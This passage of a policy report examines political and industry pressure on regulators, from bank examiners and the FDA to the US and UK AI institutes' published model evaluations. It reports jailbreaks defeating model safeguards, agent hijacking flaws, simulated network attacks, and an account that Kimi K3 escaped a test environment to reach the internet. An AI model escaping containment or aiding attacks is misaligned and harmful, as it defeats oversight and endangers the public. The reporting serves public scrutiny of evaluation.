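The local economy best explained the gap between state and federal examiners' ratings. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 50% wider. Falling house prices had a smaller effect. A harsh rating can lead to a bank closing or merging with one from another state, which eliminates local jobs, and a state agency has more reason to care about those jobs than a federal one.

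Resources mattered too. States that spent more on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

This is good evidence that an examiner's employer affects her ratings, but it is weaker evidence of political pressure, because the researchers never observed a governor or legislator pressuring anyone. State examiners might sincerely think it wrong to close a bank during a recession. The researchers' closest measure of political exposure was who controlled each banking department's budget. States where the legislature had a role in the budget tended to have more lenient examiners, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors.

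They found no support for the revolving door as an explanation. States where more examiners went on to jobs in finance had stricter examiners, which fits the skill hypothesis. Three of the four researchers had found a similar pattern in bank regulators' careers. However, they used the share of examiners who left for finance to measure both the examiners' skill and their temptation to please banks, so skill could have hidden the effect of some favours. The share is also an average for a whole state, so it can't reveal favours to one future employer.

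Fees may also have played a part. State departments charge banks in proportion to their assets, while the Fed and the FDIC don't charge for these examinations. State examiners were especially lenient with large banks. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so the data can't show whether fees were the reason.

State supervisors questioned the findings, and their national association, CSBS (2012), sent formal comments on an early draft. Two of the four authors then worked at regional Federal Reserve banks, so those two were judging their own employer's examiners against a rival's. Agarwal and colleagues had listed capture by industry as a partial explanation in that draft's abstract, but had dropped it from the abstract by 2013. The change illustrates that the gap is much better established than the reasons for it.

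### Silicon Valley Bank

The state comparison measures a lasting difference between employers, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 raises the question of what happens when one employer changes its attitude. The bank served technology companies and grew to more than $200 billion in assets. Its investments lost value as interest rates rose, and when the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on selling some of them, depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

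The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct the following month. Staff told the reviewers that supervision had changed after 2018 under Randal Quarles, President Trump's choice as the Fed's vice chair for supervision. They described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to produce more proof before reaching a conclusion, and to show that they had treated banks fairly. Staff inferred this from meetings and their superiors' behavior, as no formal policy required it.

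The delays are easy to see in the record.

| Date | What the examiners did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Reported six weaknesses in how the bank prepared for withdrawals |
| November 2021 | Considered rating its governance deficient, and postponed the decision to gather more support |
| May 2022 | Told the bank to fix its board oversight, risk management and internal audit immediately |
| August 2022 | Issued the downgrade |
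| November 2022 | Reported a weakness in how it modelled interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Warned senior officials that withdrawals were its greatest exposure in a recession |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting an enforcement agreement when the bank failed |

The examiners found many of the bank's problems, and 31 findings were still open at the end of 2022. But they took nine months to issue a downgrade they had already considered, and they underestimated the danger from the bank's investments and concentrated deposits.

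The clearest sign that politics affected behaviour is a smaller episode from 2021. Staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it without being ordered to, because they thought policymakers at the time wouldn't pursue it.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* identifies other causes. A different team had rated the bank satisfactory in May 2021, and the new team was reluctant to overturn that rating within seven months. Examiners were also less concerned because the bank was making good profits. The Fed had paused examinations during the pandemic. Its supervision staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

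The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure said the effect of the change in attitude was "difficult to judge", although interviews and records suggested it had played a role. Smith, Masters and colleagues reported Quarles's reply that the review had produced no evidence that the change had impeded supervision of the bank. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called the review's most interesting conclusions "the most nebulous". Others blamed the economy, and American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* pointed to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises.

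The staff accounts also need some caution, because an examiner whose bank has just collapsed has a good reason to blame her superiors. Michael Barr, the Biden appointee who led the review, also had a good reason to blame others, since he had taken over supervision in July 2022, eight months before the failure. But Financial Advisor's *Fed Bosses Steered Examiners Away From Probing Problems Like SVB* gives a similar account of unwritten rules changing, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people familiar with the Fed's supervision.

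### A different review under a different official

Michelle Bowman, whom Trump put in charge of supervision in 2025, had wanted an outside review since June 2023. The Fed hired the consulting firm Starling to do it. Bowman (2026) announced the first conclusions in September in *Initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank*. According to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026), the consultants concluded that staff knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. They blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion", in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. They cleared Quarles and the 2018 law that had loosened the rules for mid-sized banks.

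Both reviews describe examiners who thought it risky to act, but they disagree about who made it risky. Bowman argued that Quarles had left in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. But examiners postponed the downgrade only weeks after he left, and staff who had learned to expect resistance would not have stopped expecting it so soon. His influence is a much weaker explanation for the delays of late 2022, when Barr was in charge and the enforcement agreement was still going from office to office. Political pressure probably explains some of the early hesitation but little of the later delays.

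The new conclusions are hard to check because the Fed hasn't released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, called it an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation. Each review's conclusions supported the policies of the official in charge when it came out.

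### Fewer supervisors, and a higher bar for findings

The Fed has changed how it supervises banks. In October 2025 it published principles that tell staff to concentrate on material financial risks, as Bowman explained in a speech on the Bank for International Settlements website. In early 2026 it began reviewing examiners' outstanding findings and downgrading those below a new threshold of importance to observations that banks don't have to act on, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). Bowman has also cut the supervision division by about 30%. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026) reported in June that she had finished reorganising it. In October she announced that five regional units would supervise banks, and that banks would have to be larger before the tougher standards applied (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul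 of its bank supervision*, 2026).

There is a sensible case for this. Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having 31 open findings, many of them about matters such as managing passwords and suppliers. Bowman concluded in *Modernizing financial regulation* that "more findings do not equal better supervision". The Fed also now requires examination teams to report every month on any matter where they were unsure whether to act, which should help with the hesitation that both reviews described.

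But some of the most useful early warnings about the bank concerned its procedures. In 2021 and 2022 examiners criticised its stress tests, emergency plans and board oversight, while its financial results still looked strong. The Fed's 2023 review faulted examiners for giving too much weight to those results. Under the new standard, an examiner may have to show that a badly designed stress test is a material financial risk before anything has gone wrong, much the same burden of proof staff complained about before.

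It is too early to say whether the new approach misses more dangers. Repeating the comparison of state and federal examiners would help, because the gap should shrink if federal examiners have become milder and state examiners haven't changed. But the Fed is also rewriting the rating system (FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight*), which will make old and new ratings harder to compare.

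The Fed is unusually well protected from politicians. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and it funds itself without money from Congress. Presidents have still changed its approach to supervision by choosing the person in charge.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The FDA made its decisions on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, in public and within three months, whereas bank ratings are confidential and change slowly. In March 2020, when doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, President Trump repeatedly promoted the drug as a possible breakthrough. On 28 March the FDA issued an emergency authorisation that let hospitals give hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, from the national stockpile to patients who couldn't join a clinical trial.

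The FDA can authorise a drug for emergency use without proof that it works, as long as the agency finds it reasonable to believe that the drug may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The evidence in March was mostly laboratory experiments and small, badly controlled studies.

Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that develops treatments for health emergencies, said that political appointees had pressed for much wider access to the drugs. He said the limited authorisation was a compromise that kept them under doctors' supervision. The health department disputed his allegations, which he made after losing his post. The authorisation could also be explained without political pressure, because doctors in several countries were already trying the drugs and could prescribe them without the FDA's help.

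In early June a large British trial, RECOVERY, found no benefit. In the final results, 27% of hospital patients who received hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received only usual care. The FDA withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, saying the drugs were unlikely to work and could cause serious heart problems. Trump had said a few weeks earlier that he was taking hydroxychloroquine himself. Democrats on a House committee later reported that White House advisers had pressed the FDA to restore the authorisation, but the agency never did.

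Political pressure therefore seems to have had most effect while the evidence was weak. In March nobody could show that the president was wrong, but by June the results of a trial with more than 4,000 patients were public. AI evaluators are more often in the position the FDA was in that March. They cannot use a large trial to measure how much a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon, so a minister who prefers a mild conclusion will usually find some evidence for it.

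### The Pentagon's testing office

The hydroxychloroquine dispute concerned one decision, but at the Pentagon's testing office, officials reduced the overall supply of findings. The office, called the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether new weapons work and are safe for their users. Congress created it in 1983 and made it responsible for live-ammunition tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armoured vehicle.

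Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025 that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget, according to Defense News. In 2026 the office took all its public reports off its website, including some that had been available for years. Reading them now requires a Defense Department identity card, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports. An official told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

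That danger is real, since AI is good at combining scattered facts. But removing old reports does little to reduce it, because adversaries have had years to copy them. Secrecy also doesn't explain why the office needed so many fewer staff. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, called it "suspicious" that the cuts came before the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027. In June the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, warned that the Pentagon would field new weapons faster than the office could catch their faults.

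No one has shown that an official altered a test result. But the Pentagon office has a quarter of its former staff, so it can't examine as many weapons as before. The public can't read its findings, despite a law requiring it to publish and four decades of reports. The case closely resembles the halt to publication at the US AI institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which has no law requiring it to publish.

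### Reputation as protection

Some agencies have resisted politicians and industry for long periods. The best-known explanation comes from Daniel Carpenter, who also led the research on FDA deadlines. He argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power has come mainly from its reputation. He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that the agency's power depends heavily on "the way it is viewed by different audiences", such as doctors, drug companies, judges, politicians and patients.

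A good reputation protects an agency because it makes interference risky. A senator who wants the FDA to approve a drug has to persuade voters that the FDA is wrong, and if they trust the agency more than they trust him, the attempt hurts him. Drug companies also have reason to be careful. Doctors prescribe their products partly because the FDA approved them, so a company that convinces people the FDA is incompetent also reduces trust in its own products.

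The FDA's guidance on Covid-19 vaccines fits this account well. In autumn 2020 the White House held up a standard that asked companies to follow volunteers for about two months after their last dose before applying for authorisation. The FDA published the standard on 6 October in a document for its outside advisers, and the White House gave way the same day. Nine vaccine makers had already publicly promised not to seek approval until they had met scientific standards. They needed people to trust their vaccines, so on this question they had an interest in a strong FDA.

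Carpenter's theory also challenges the idea that industries always capture the agencies that regulate them, and *Regulating by Repute* discusses his book in those terms. But the wish to protect its reputation can also lead an agency to delay good drugs. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the book for offering little insight into what motivates regulators.

Reputation doesn't protect an agency from everything, either. The FDA had a strong reputation in March 2020, and it still authorised hydroxychloroquine. In 2025 it lost many staff to layoffs and resignations. A former employee of its drug centre quoted the former commissioner Robert Califf as saying that "the FDA as we’ve known it is finished" (Asterisk's *Reputation FDA's Version*). A politician who thinks his supporters distrust experts will suffer much less political damage from interfering.

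### Whether a young institute can have it

By Carpenter's reasoning, an AI institute is safe from interference only if outsiders would object and politicians would care about their objections. Companies, universities, safety groups and members of both parties have defended the American institute. But few voters have heard of it, and the halt to publication was still in force five months after it began, so the objections evidently did the White House little political harm.

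An institute would also earn a wider reputation by publishing, so officials who stop it from publishing hide its current findings and keep it from gaining public trust that might help it resist them later. An established agency can rely on its past record for a while, but the American institute had published only a handful of assessments before the halt.

Britain's AI Security Institute is in a better position, because it can still publish some results and AI companies cite its work in their own reports. This gives it a good reputation among specialists, which helps it hire and get access to models. That reputation might help less if a prime minister wanted the institute to say less publicly, since specialists are a small group and most already have other complaints about AI policy.

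The FDA won much of its public trust when Frances Kelsey held up the approval of thalidomide. AI evaluators can't hold up a model's release, and when they find a flaw, the company usually fixes it before anyone gets hurt. That is the best result for the public, but it gives people no reason to remember the evaluators' institute. The institute's reputation would gain far more from a published warning that the company ignored and events then confirmed.

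## What the AI institutes have tested and published

Outsiders can compare what an institute publishes with what it claims to have tested, though they can't watch the evaluators at work. This is easiest for the American institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because its eight reports on particular models fit in a short table. It published the first two as the AI Safety Institute and the other six as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

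| Date | Model and developer | Country | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic (joint with UK) | US | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards |
| 18 December 2024 | o1, OpenAI (joint with UK) | US | Biology, cyber, software |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, DeepSeek | China | General ability, cyber, security, cost, censorship |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | China | General ability, cyber, censorship |
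| 1 May 2026 | V4 Pro, DeepSeek | China | General ability, cyber, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | China | General ability, cyber, security, safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI (joint with UK) | China | Cyber |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | China | Cyber |

The table leaves out guidance documents and notes on testing methods. It may also be missing a report, because NIST's index of the institute's publications has no entry for Kimi K2 Thinking.

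In spring 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk. By 1 May it had published five reports covering seven models. If the 40 evaluations included tests of Chinese models, the public had seen results for about one in six. If they included only tests under agreements with American companies, the public had seen results for two, or 5%. The published share would be larger if the institute counted several tests of one model separately, as it may have done. Even so, it was keeping most of its results private well before officials told it in June to stop publishing.

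### What stopped in June 2026

The institute still published some research after the June instruction, so the Associated Press's November report that it had stopped was too broad. Three of the eight reports in the table came out in the six months after the instruction, the same number as in the 12 months before it. The institute also kept issuing guidance, including a document on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

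The instruction that Gizmodo summarised would, if read literally, also cover reports on Chinese models. Officials may have made an exception for those reports, lifted the pause without announcing it, or meant it to cover only tests that American companies had agreed to. The administration hasn't published the instruction, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

The institute's most recent published report on an American model, on o1, came out a month before President Trump took office. The reports had stopped before the June instruction, so it can't have ended them, though it may have kept evaluators from resuming them.

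The reports still include American models for comparison. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 57% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 scores 21%. To measure the American models' full capabilities, evaluators used versions that had some safeguards switched off and aren't available to the public.

A month after the instruction, the institute published a figure for the hacking ability of the American model that had worried officials most. Security concerns therefore can't explain a complete silence on American models, though they could explain why the institute publishes less about those models' weaknesses. The GLM-5.2 report does cover some of those weaknesses, but American models came out ahead in most of its comparisons, so their makers had little reason to object to the publicity. For example, American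 models refused more of the sensitive biology questions.

### Why the recent reports all concern Chinese models

Access probably explains a lot. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. The evaluators downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the website Hugging Face and ran the model on their own servers, so they didn't need Z.ai's consent.

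Other organisations have tested Z.ai's models just as freely. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. Japan's institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

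But open weights don't explain everything, because American companies release open-weight models too. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included scores for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI had therefore tested an American model that it could have reported on without anyone's permission, but it used the model only for comparison.

The institute's mandate is the most likely reason. It directs evaluators towards the models of foreign adversaries, and a warning about Chinese software suits an administration that wants the world to buy American. A shortage of staff would have the same effect, because an institute with a few dozen people can finish a report on a downloaded model faster than a report it has to discuss with a company.

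Although the list of subjects is selective, several signs suggest that the evaluators measured fairly. When CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, it chose its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't drop the ones that came out badly for American models. It put V4 about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. But it also found V4 cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests, a result unfavorable to OpenAI. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, the evaluators used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

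British evaluators, who answer to a different government, also tested two of the same models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American evaluators found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of an Anthropic model from four months earlier, the short end of the British range. If they had wanted to exaggerate the American lead, they would have reported a longer gap.

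### One week with Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. On the 23rd, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, the model completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build attacks.

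The official assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber abilities, and the evaluators ran only some of those tests because of how the company hosted the model. In August, the model escaped from other researchers' test environment and reached the open internet, according to Khanna's letter to the commerce secretary, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP released. The official assessment showed that the model was weaker at hacking than its American rivals, but not that it might break out of its surroundings to reach a goal.

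The UK's AI Security Institute studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, so its staff could have tested for this. There is no sign that anyone discouraged them. A week is little time for testing, and governments that summer mostly wanted to know about hacking. The narrower scope was arguably worth it, because publishing before the weights were released gave defenders some warning.

### The missing censorship scores

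Khanna's other complaint is about a kind of test that evaluators stopped publishing. The test produces a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model goes along with when asked about sensitive subjects. Trump's AI Action Plan called for such studies in July 2025, and the DeepSeek report two months later had a section on them. This addition is the clearest case in the record of politicians changing what a published report covers.

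Evaluators next tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship. It scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly as high as the most censored DeepSeek model, but it scored 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The four reports since then contain no censorship scores.

The June instruction can't be the original reason for leaving out the scores, because the report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first without them, came out on 1 May. Khanna accused the institute of a "refusal to publish", which implies that evaluators ran the tests and withheld the results. Nobody has shown that they did, and they may have stopped running the tests.

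The evaluators might have dropped the censorship tests for ordinary reasons. They evaluated V4 in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and cyberattacks became the government's main worry about AI. The institute also lost a director that month. Censorship tests in four languages take work, and the evaluators had just expanded their list of questions. The results for Kimi K2 would also have made the subject seem less urgent in Washington, because few Americans talk to chatbots in Chinese. There is no evidence that the evaluators wanted to avoid annoying Beijing, though the dates would fit that explanation too.

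The most probable explanation is that a small staff moved to work that seemed more important. If so, the evaluators dropped a task that the president's plan had given them, and the public complaint came from a congressman in the other party.

### The exercise NIST didn't report

The American government was withholding test results before Trump returned to office. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. NIST organised the event with the company Humane Intelligence under a programme called ARIA. It never published the results, reportedly because of political pressure, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

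WIRED, which revealed the story in August 2025, cited anonymous sources who said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One former insider said it had already become very difficult to publish under Biden. On this account, officials acted on a guess about what their next superiors would dislike, without the new government having to forbid anything. Bank examiners did much the same in 2021, when they dropped an enforcement agreement because they didn't expect support for it.

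NIST might also have been slow, or had doubts about the quality of a two-day exercise. In November 2025 it eventually published a different report from the same programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for testing, including a meal planner. The new administration therefore didn't object to everything ARIA produced, and it even asked for similar attack exercises in its own plans.

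Still, this is one of the few cases in which people familiar with the decision have said that a public body withheld finished work for political reasons. The case involves a sister programme rather than the institute itself, and the sources are unnamed. With those qualifications, it is stronger evidence than anything critics have produced about companies.

### Changes of wording

In March 2025 NIST sent new terms to the organisations in its AI safety consortium. The new terms dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members, and asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed work on tracing the origin of digital content and labelling AI-generated material, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprinted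 WIRED article. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the instruction had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

These changes are good evidence of pressure on what evaluators study, since NIST put the new priorities in writing. Their effect on published tests of models is harder to find. Neither of the 2024 reports covers fairness, so the new wording didn't remove a subject the institute had been reporting on. The wording probably had more effect on the consortium's work on fake images and misinformation, because researchers applying to join would quickly learn which topics to leave out of their applications.

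The shift towards security also began before the Trump administration. A consortium member wrote in Tech Policy Press that she had asked for bias and discrimination to feature in every working group, but that the group on society and technology instead became one on safety and security. In November 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce, under Biden's commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, announced a taskforce to carry out joint national security assessments of AI. The Trump administration sped up the shift, then introduced the phrase about ideological bias.

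### The testing framework

The executive order of June 2026 asked officials to write the rules for voluntary testing of new models. They finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. A week earlier, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* (Hale, 2026) reported that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had sued federal agencies for information. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents in a letter from the White House cyber office, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

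The framework matters more than any single report because it should settle which models the government tests and who hears the results. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency also decide when a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the senator's letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department, which houses the institute, is only consulted on the design of the classified tests. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a model went untested because it fell below the threshold or because somebody made an exception.

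Keeping part of the framework secret is sensible, because a company that knew the exact tests could train its model to do well on them, and a foreign government could learn what American officials consider dangerous. But AI companies that take part must know roughly what they are agreeing to, so the secrecy mostly keeps information from the public and researchers. The government could publish the threshold and the list of people who receive results while keeping the test questions classified. Protect Democracy worries that the framework could conceal political interference or corruption. No evidence supports this worry so far, but it would be difficult to disprove while the documents are secret.

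### The narrower British remit

In February 2025, when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) reported that it would also stop working on the AI-fuelled spread of disinformation. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had called for less regulation of AI, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the final declaration. On the day of the announcement, Vance told a conference in Munich that European governments, including Britain's, were suppressing free speech.

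Ministers were keen on good relations with the new administration in Washington, but that may not explain the announcement, which they must have prepared before Vance's Munich speech. The institute had also never done much work on bias. Its first substantial results, from May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, AI systems acting on their own, and safeguards. Its staff knew most about those subjects, and Britain already had regulators for discrimination and data protection. The same announcement gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office.

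The institute also did some work on politics. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published a study in *Science* of how well chatbots change people's political opinions, with almost 77,000 British participants. They found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If ministers had wanted to keep evaluators away from anything resembling disinformation, they would probably not have welcomed this study.

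The change of remit therefore seems to have confirmed the institute's existing work more than redirected it. Its lasting effect may be on new ideas, since an evaluator who wants to test whether a model treats job applicants of different races equally now has to argue against a public statement by the government.

### Models without names

British evaluators have published much more than the Americans about leading Western models, but for some time they did not name the models. In May 2024 they referred to the five models they had tested by colours, such as Red and Purple. Their *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, a survey of two years of testing, also kept the models and their developers anonymous. It reported that experts had needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months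 later.

Anonymity benefits the companies because customers can't switch to a rival over a bad result, so an institute that can't demand access has a reason to offer it. It also keeps the evaluators out of disputes about rankings and avoids telling criminals which chatbot to try first. That last reason is convincing when a company hasn't yet fixed a flaw, but much less so when a newer version has replaced the model.

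The UK institute has named more models in 2026. It published an assessment of Mythos in April and later one of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This may be a sign of growing confidence, but a company can tolerate a report that its model is among the strongest tested, and some of its customers will be impressed. A headline about a weak safeguard would do it more harm.

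One important counterexample is the joint report of November 2024, in which both institutes named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said that publicly known methods had got past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had signed its agreement with the American institute less than three months earlier. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called that agreement and one other "first-of-their-kind". Anthropic continued to give both institutes its models after the report.

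### Findings in the companies' own documents

The system cards that Transformer compared list several flaws that British evaluators found and none that American evaluators found. The UK institute's larger budget and staff are an obvious reason for the difference.

But the American evaluators have shown they can find such flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in its ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer for a person. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. British evaluators had sent the company more than a dozen reports.

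So the American institute's absence from the 2026 cards needs further explanation. Its evaluators may have spent their time measuring what models can do, or passed their findings only to other officials. After June, companies may also have thought it unwise to publish the findings of an agency that the White House had told to stay quiet. The American evaluators probably found something, because their British colleagues found several flaws in the same models. But the cards alone don't show whether the Americans missed the flaws or reported them privately.

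Because the company writes the card, it can also leave findings out. If evaluators report ten flaws, and the company fixes seven and describes only those, it will look to readers as if the company fixed every flaw the evaluators found. Every sentence in the card would be true, and an evaluator who wanted to correct the impression would have to publish the other three flaws.

Companies may also have a say over what an institute itself publishes. They see British findings first and can object, but it is unclear whether they can insist on changes, because neither the British nor the US government appears to have published its testing agreements in full. In the United States, one type of research contract with federal agencies bars officials from disclosing a partner's trade secrets and lets them keep some joint results confidential for up to five years. CAISI signed a contract of this type with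 OpenMined, a non-profit.

The best-documented example of a company's control over the text of an evaluator's report comes from outside government. METR, the non-profit that tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report before publication. METR said that no other report on its website had required this. Legal review can protect commercial secrets, but it is hard to see why that would require communications staff. The approval requirement doesn't prove that OpenAI changed anything important, but it does mean that METR had to consider what OpenAI would accept while writing the report.

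### Tests that nobody proposed

All these cases left some trace, such as a missing section, an altered form or a lawsuit over a document. The pressures that worry critics most might leave none. Suppose an evaluator proposes ten tests for a new model, and her manager rejects two because they would annoy a minister. The institute runs the other eight, but there will be emails about the rejected two, which a court or a parliamentary committee might obtain one day.

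An evaluator with ten ideas for tests may propose only eight because he remembers what happened to a colleague's ideas. The institute runs those eight and publishes the same kind of report as it did in her case, but no email records why the other two were left out. Another evaluator may propose eight because she thinks the other two would waste computing time, and she may be right.

Comparing institutes can sometimes help explain why one of them hasn't published on a subject. If the British institute has published on it and the American one hasn't, the test is possible, and it is reasonable to ask why only one of them ran it. The comparison doesn't help when both institutes are under the same pressure or share the same assumptions, and they do exchange staff, methods and results. Neither institute has published a list of the tests its evaluators considered and decided against.

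## Rules meant to change the incentives

No rule requires the British or American institute to list the tests its evaluators considered and rejected, but a government could write one. Governments have tried many rules to keep officials independent, and researchers have measured the effects of some. Most of the rules ease one pressure on evaluators, and several make another worse.

### Cooling-off periods and recusal

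A cooling-off period bars former officials from taking certain jobs or lobbying certain people for a time after they leave office. This eases career pressure, because a company has less reason to reward an official who can't yet work or speak for it. Existing rules differ mainly in whether they restrict jobs or only lobbying.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Length | Can it keep someone out of a job? |
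|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal statute | Federal employees, with extra limits for senior ones | One year to life | No, only out of some contact with government |
| US rule on bank examiners | Examiners in charge of a bank | One year | Yes, at that bank |
| UK business appointment rules | Civil servants and ministers | Up to two years | It can delay the job, but enforcement is weak |
| EU Staff Regulations | EU staff | Two years | Yes |

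Section 207 of the US federal criminal code permanently bars a former evaluator from contacting the government on a company's behalf to influence a specific matter she personally worked on, such as a testing agreement. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Breaking these rules can lead to prison. But the evaluator can join the company the day after she leaves and advise it in private on how government testers work. The rules don't limit a company that wants her for her skill at breaking safeguards, so the statute does little to change the incentive behind the favour hypothesis.

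A companion law, section 208, bars officials from working on matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. It applies once talks have begun, so it doesn't cover an evaluator who plans to apply next year.

Congress wrote a stricter rule for bank examiners in 2004. An examiner who led a bank's supervision for at least two months of her last year on the job can't take pay from that bank for a year after leaving. This rules out the job most likely to be a reward for leniency, but she can still work for thousands of other banks. An AI evaluator may test every leading company's model within a year, and the same rule would then shut her out of all the best-paid jobs in her field.

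In October 2025 the British government closed the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which reviewed the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials took after leaving government. The Civil Service Commission took over the officials' cases, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over the former ministers'. Departments still decide on everyone else. Officials below the senior grades need permission only in certain cases, for instance if they have had official dealings with the new employer, which would seem to include an evaluator who has tested its models. The department can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but if someone ignores the conditions it can do little beyond making the breach public.

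EU staff, including those at the AI Office, must report new jobs for two years after leaving. If a job relates to their last three years of work at the institution and could conflict with its interests, the institution can forbid it. Managers have been reluctant to use this power. In 2020 the European Ombudsman found that the European Banking Authority should have forbidden its executive director, Adam Farkas, from going to run a finance industry lobby group.

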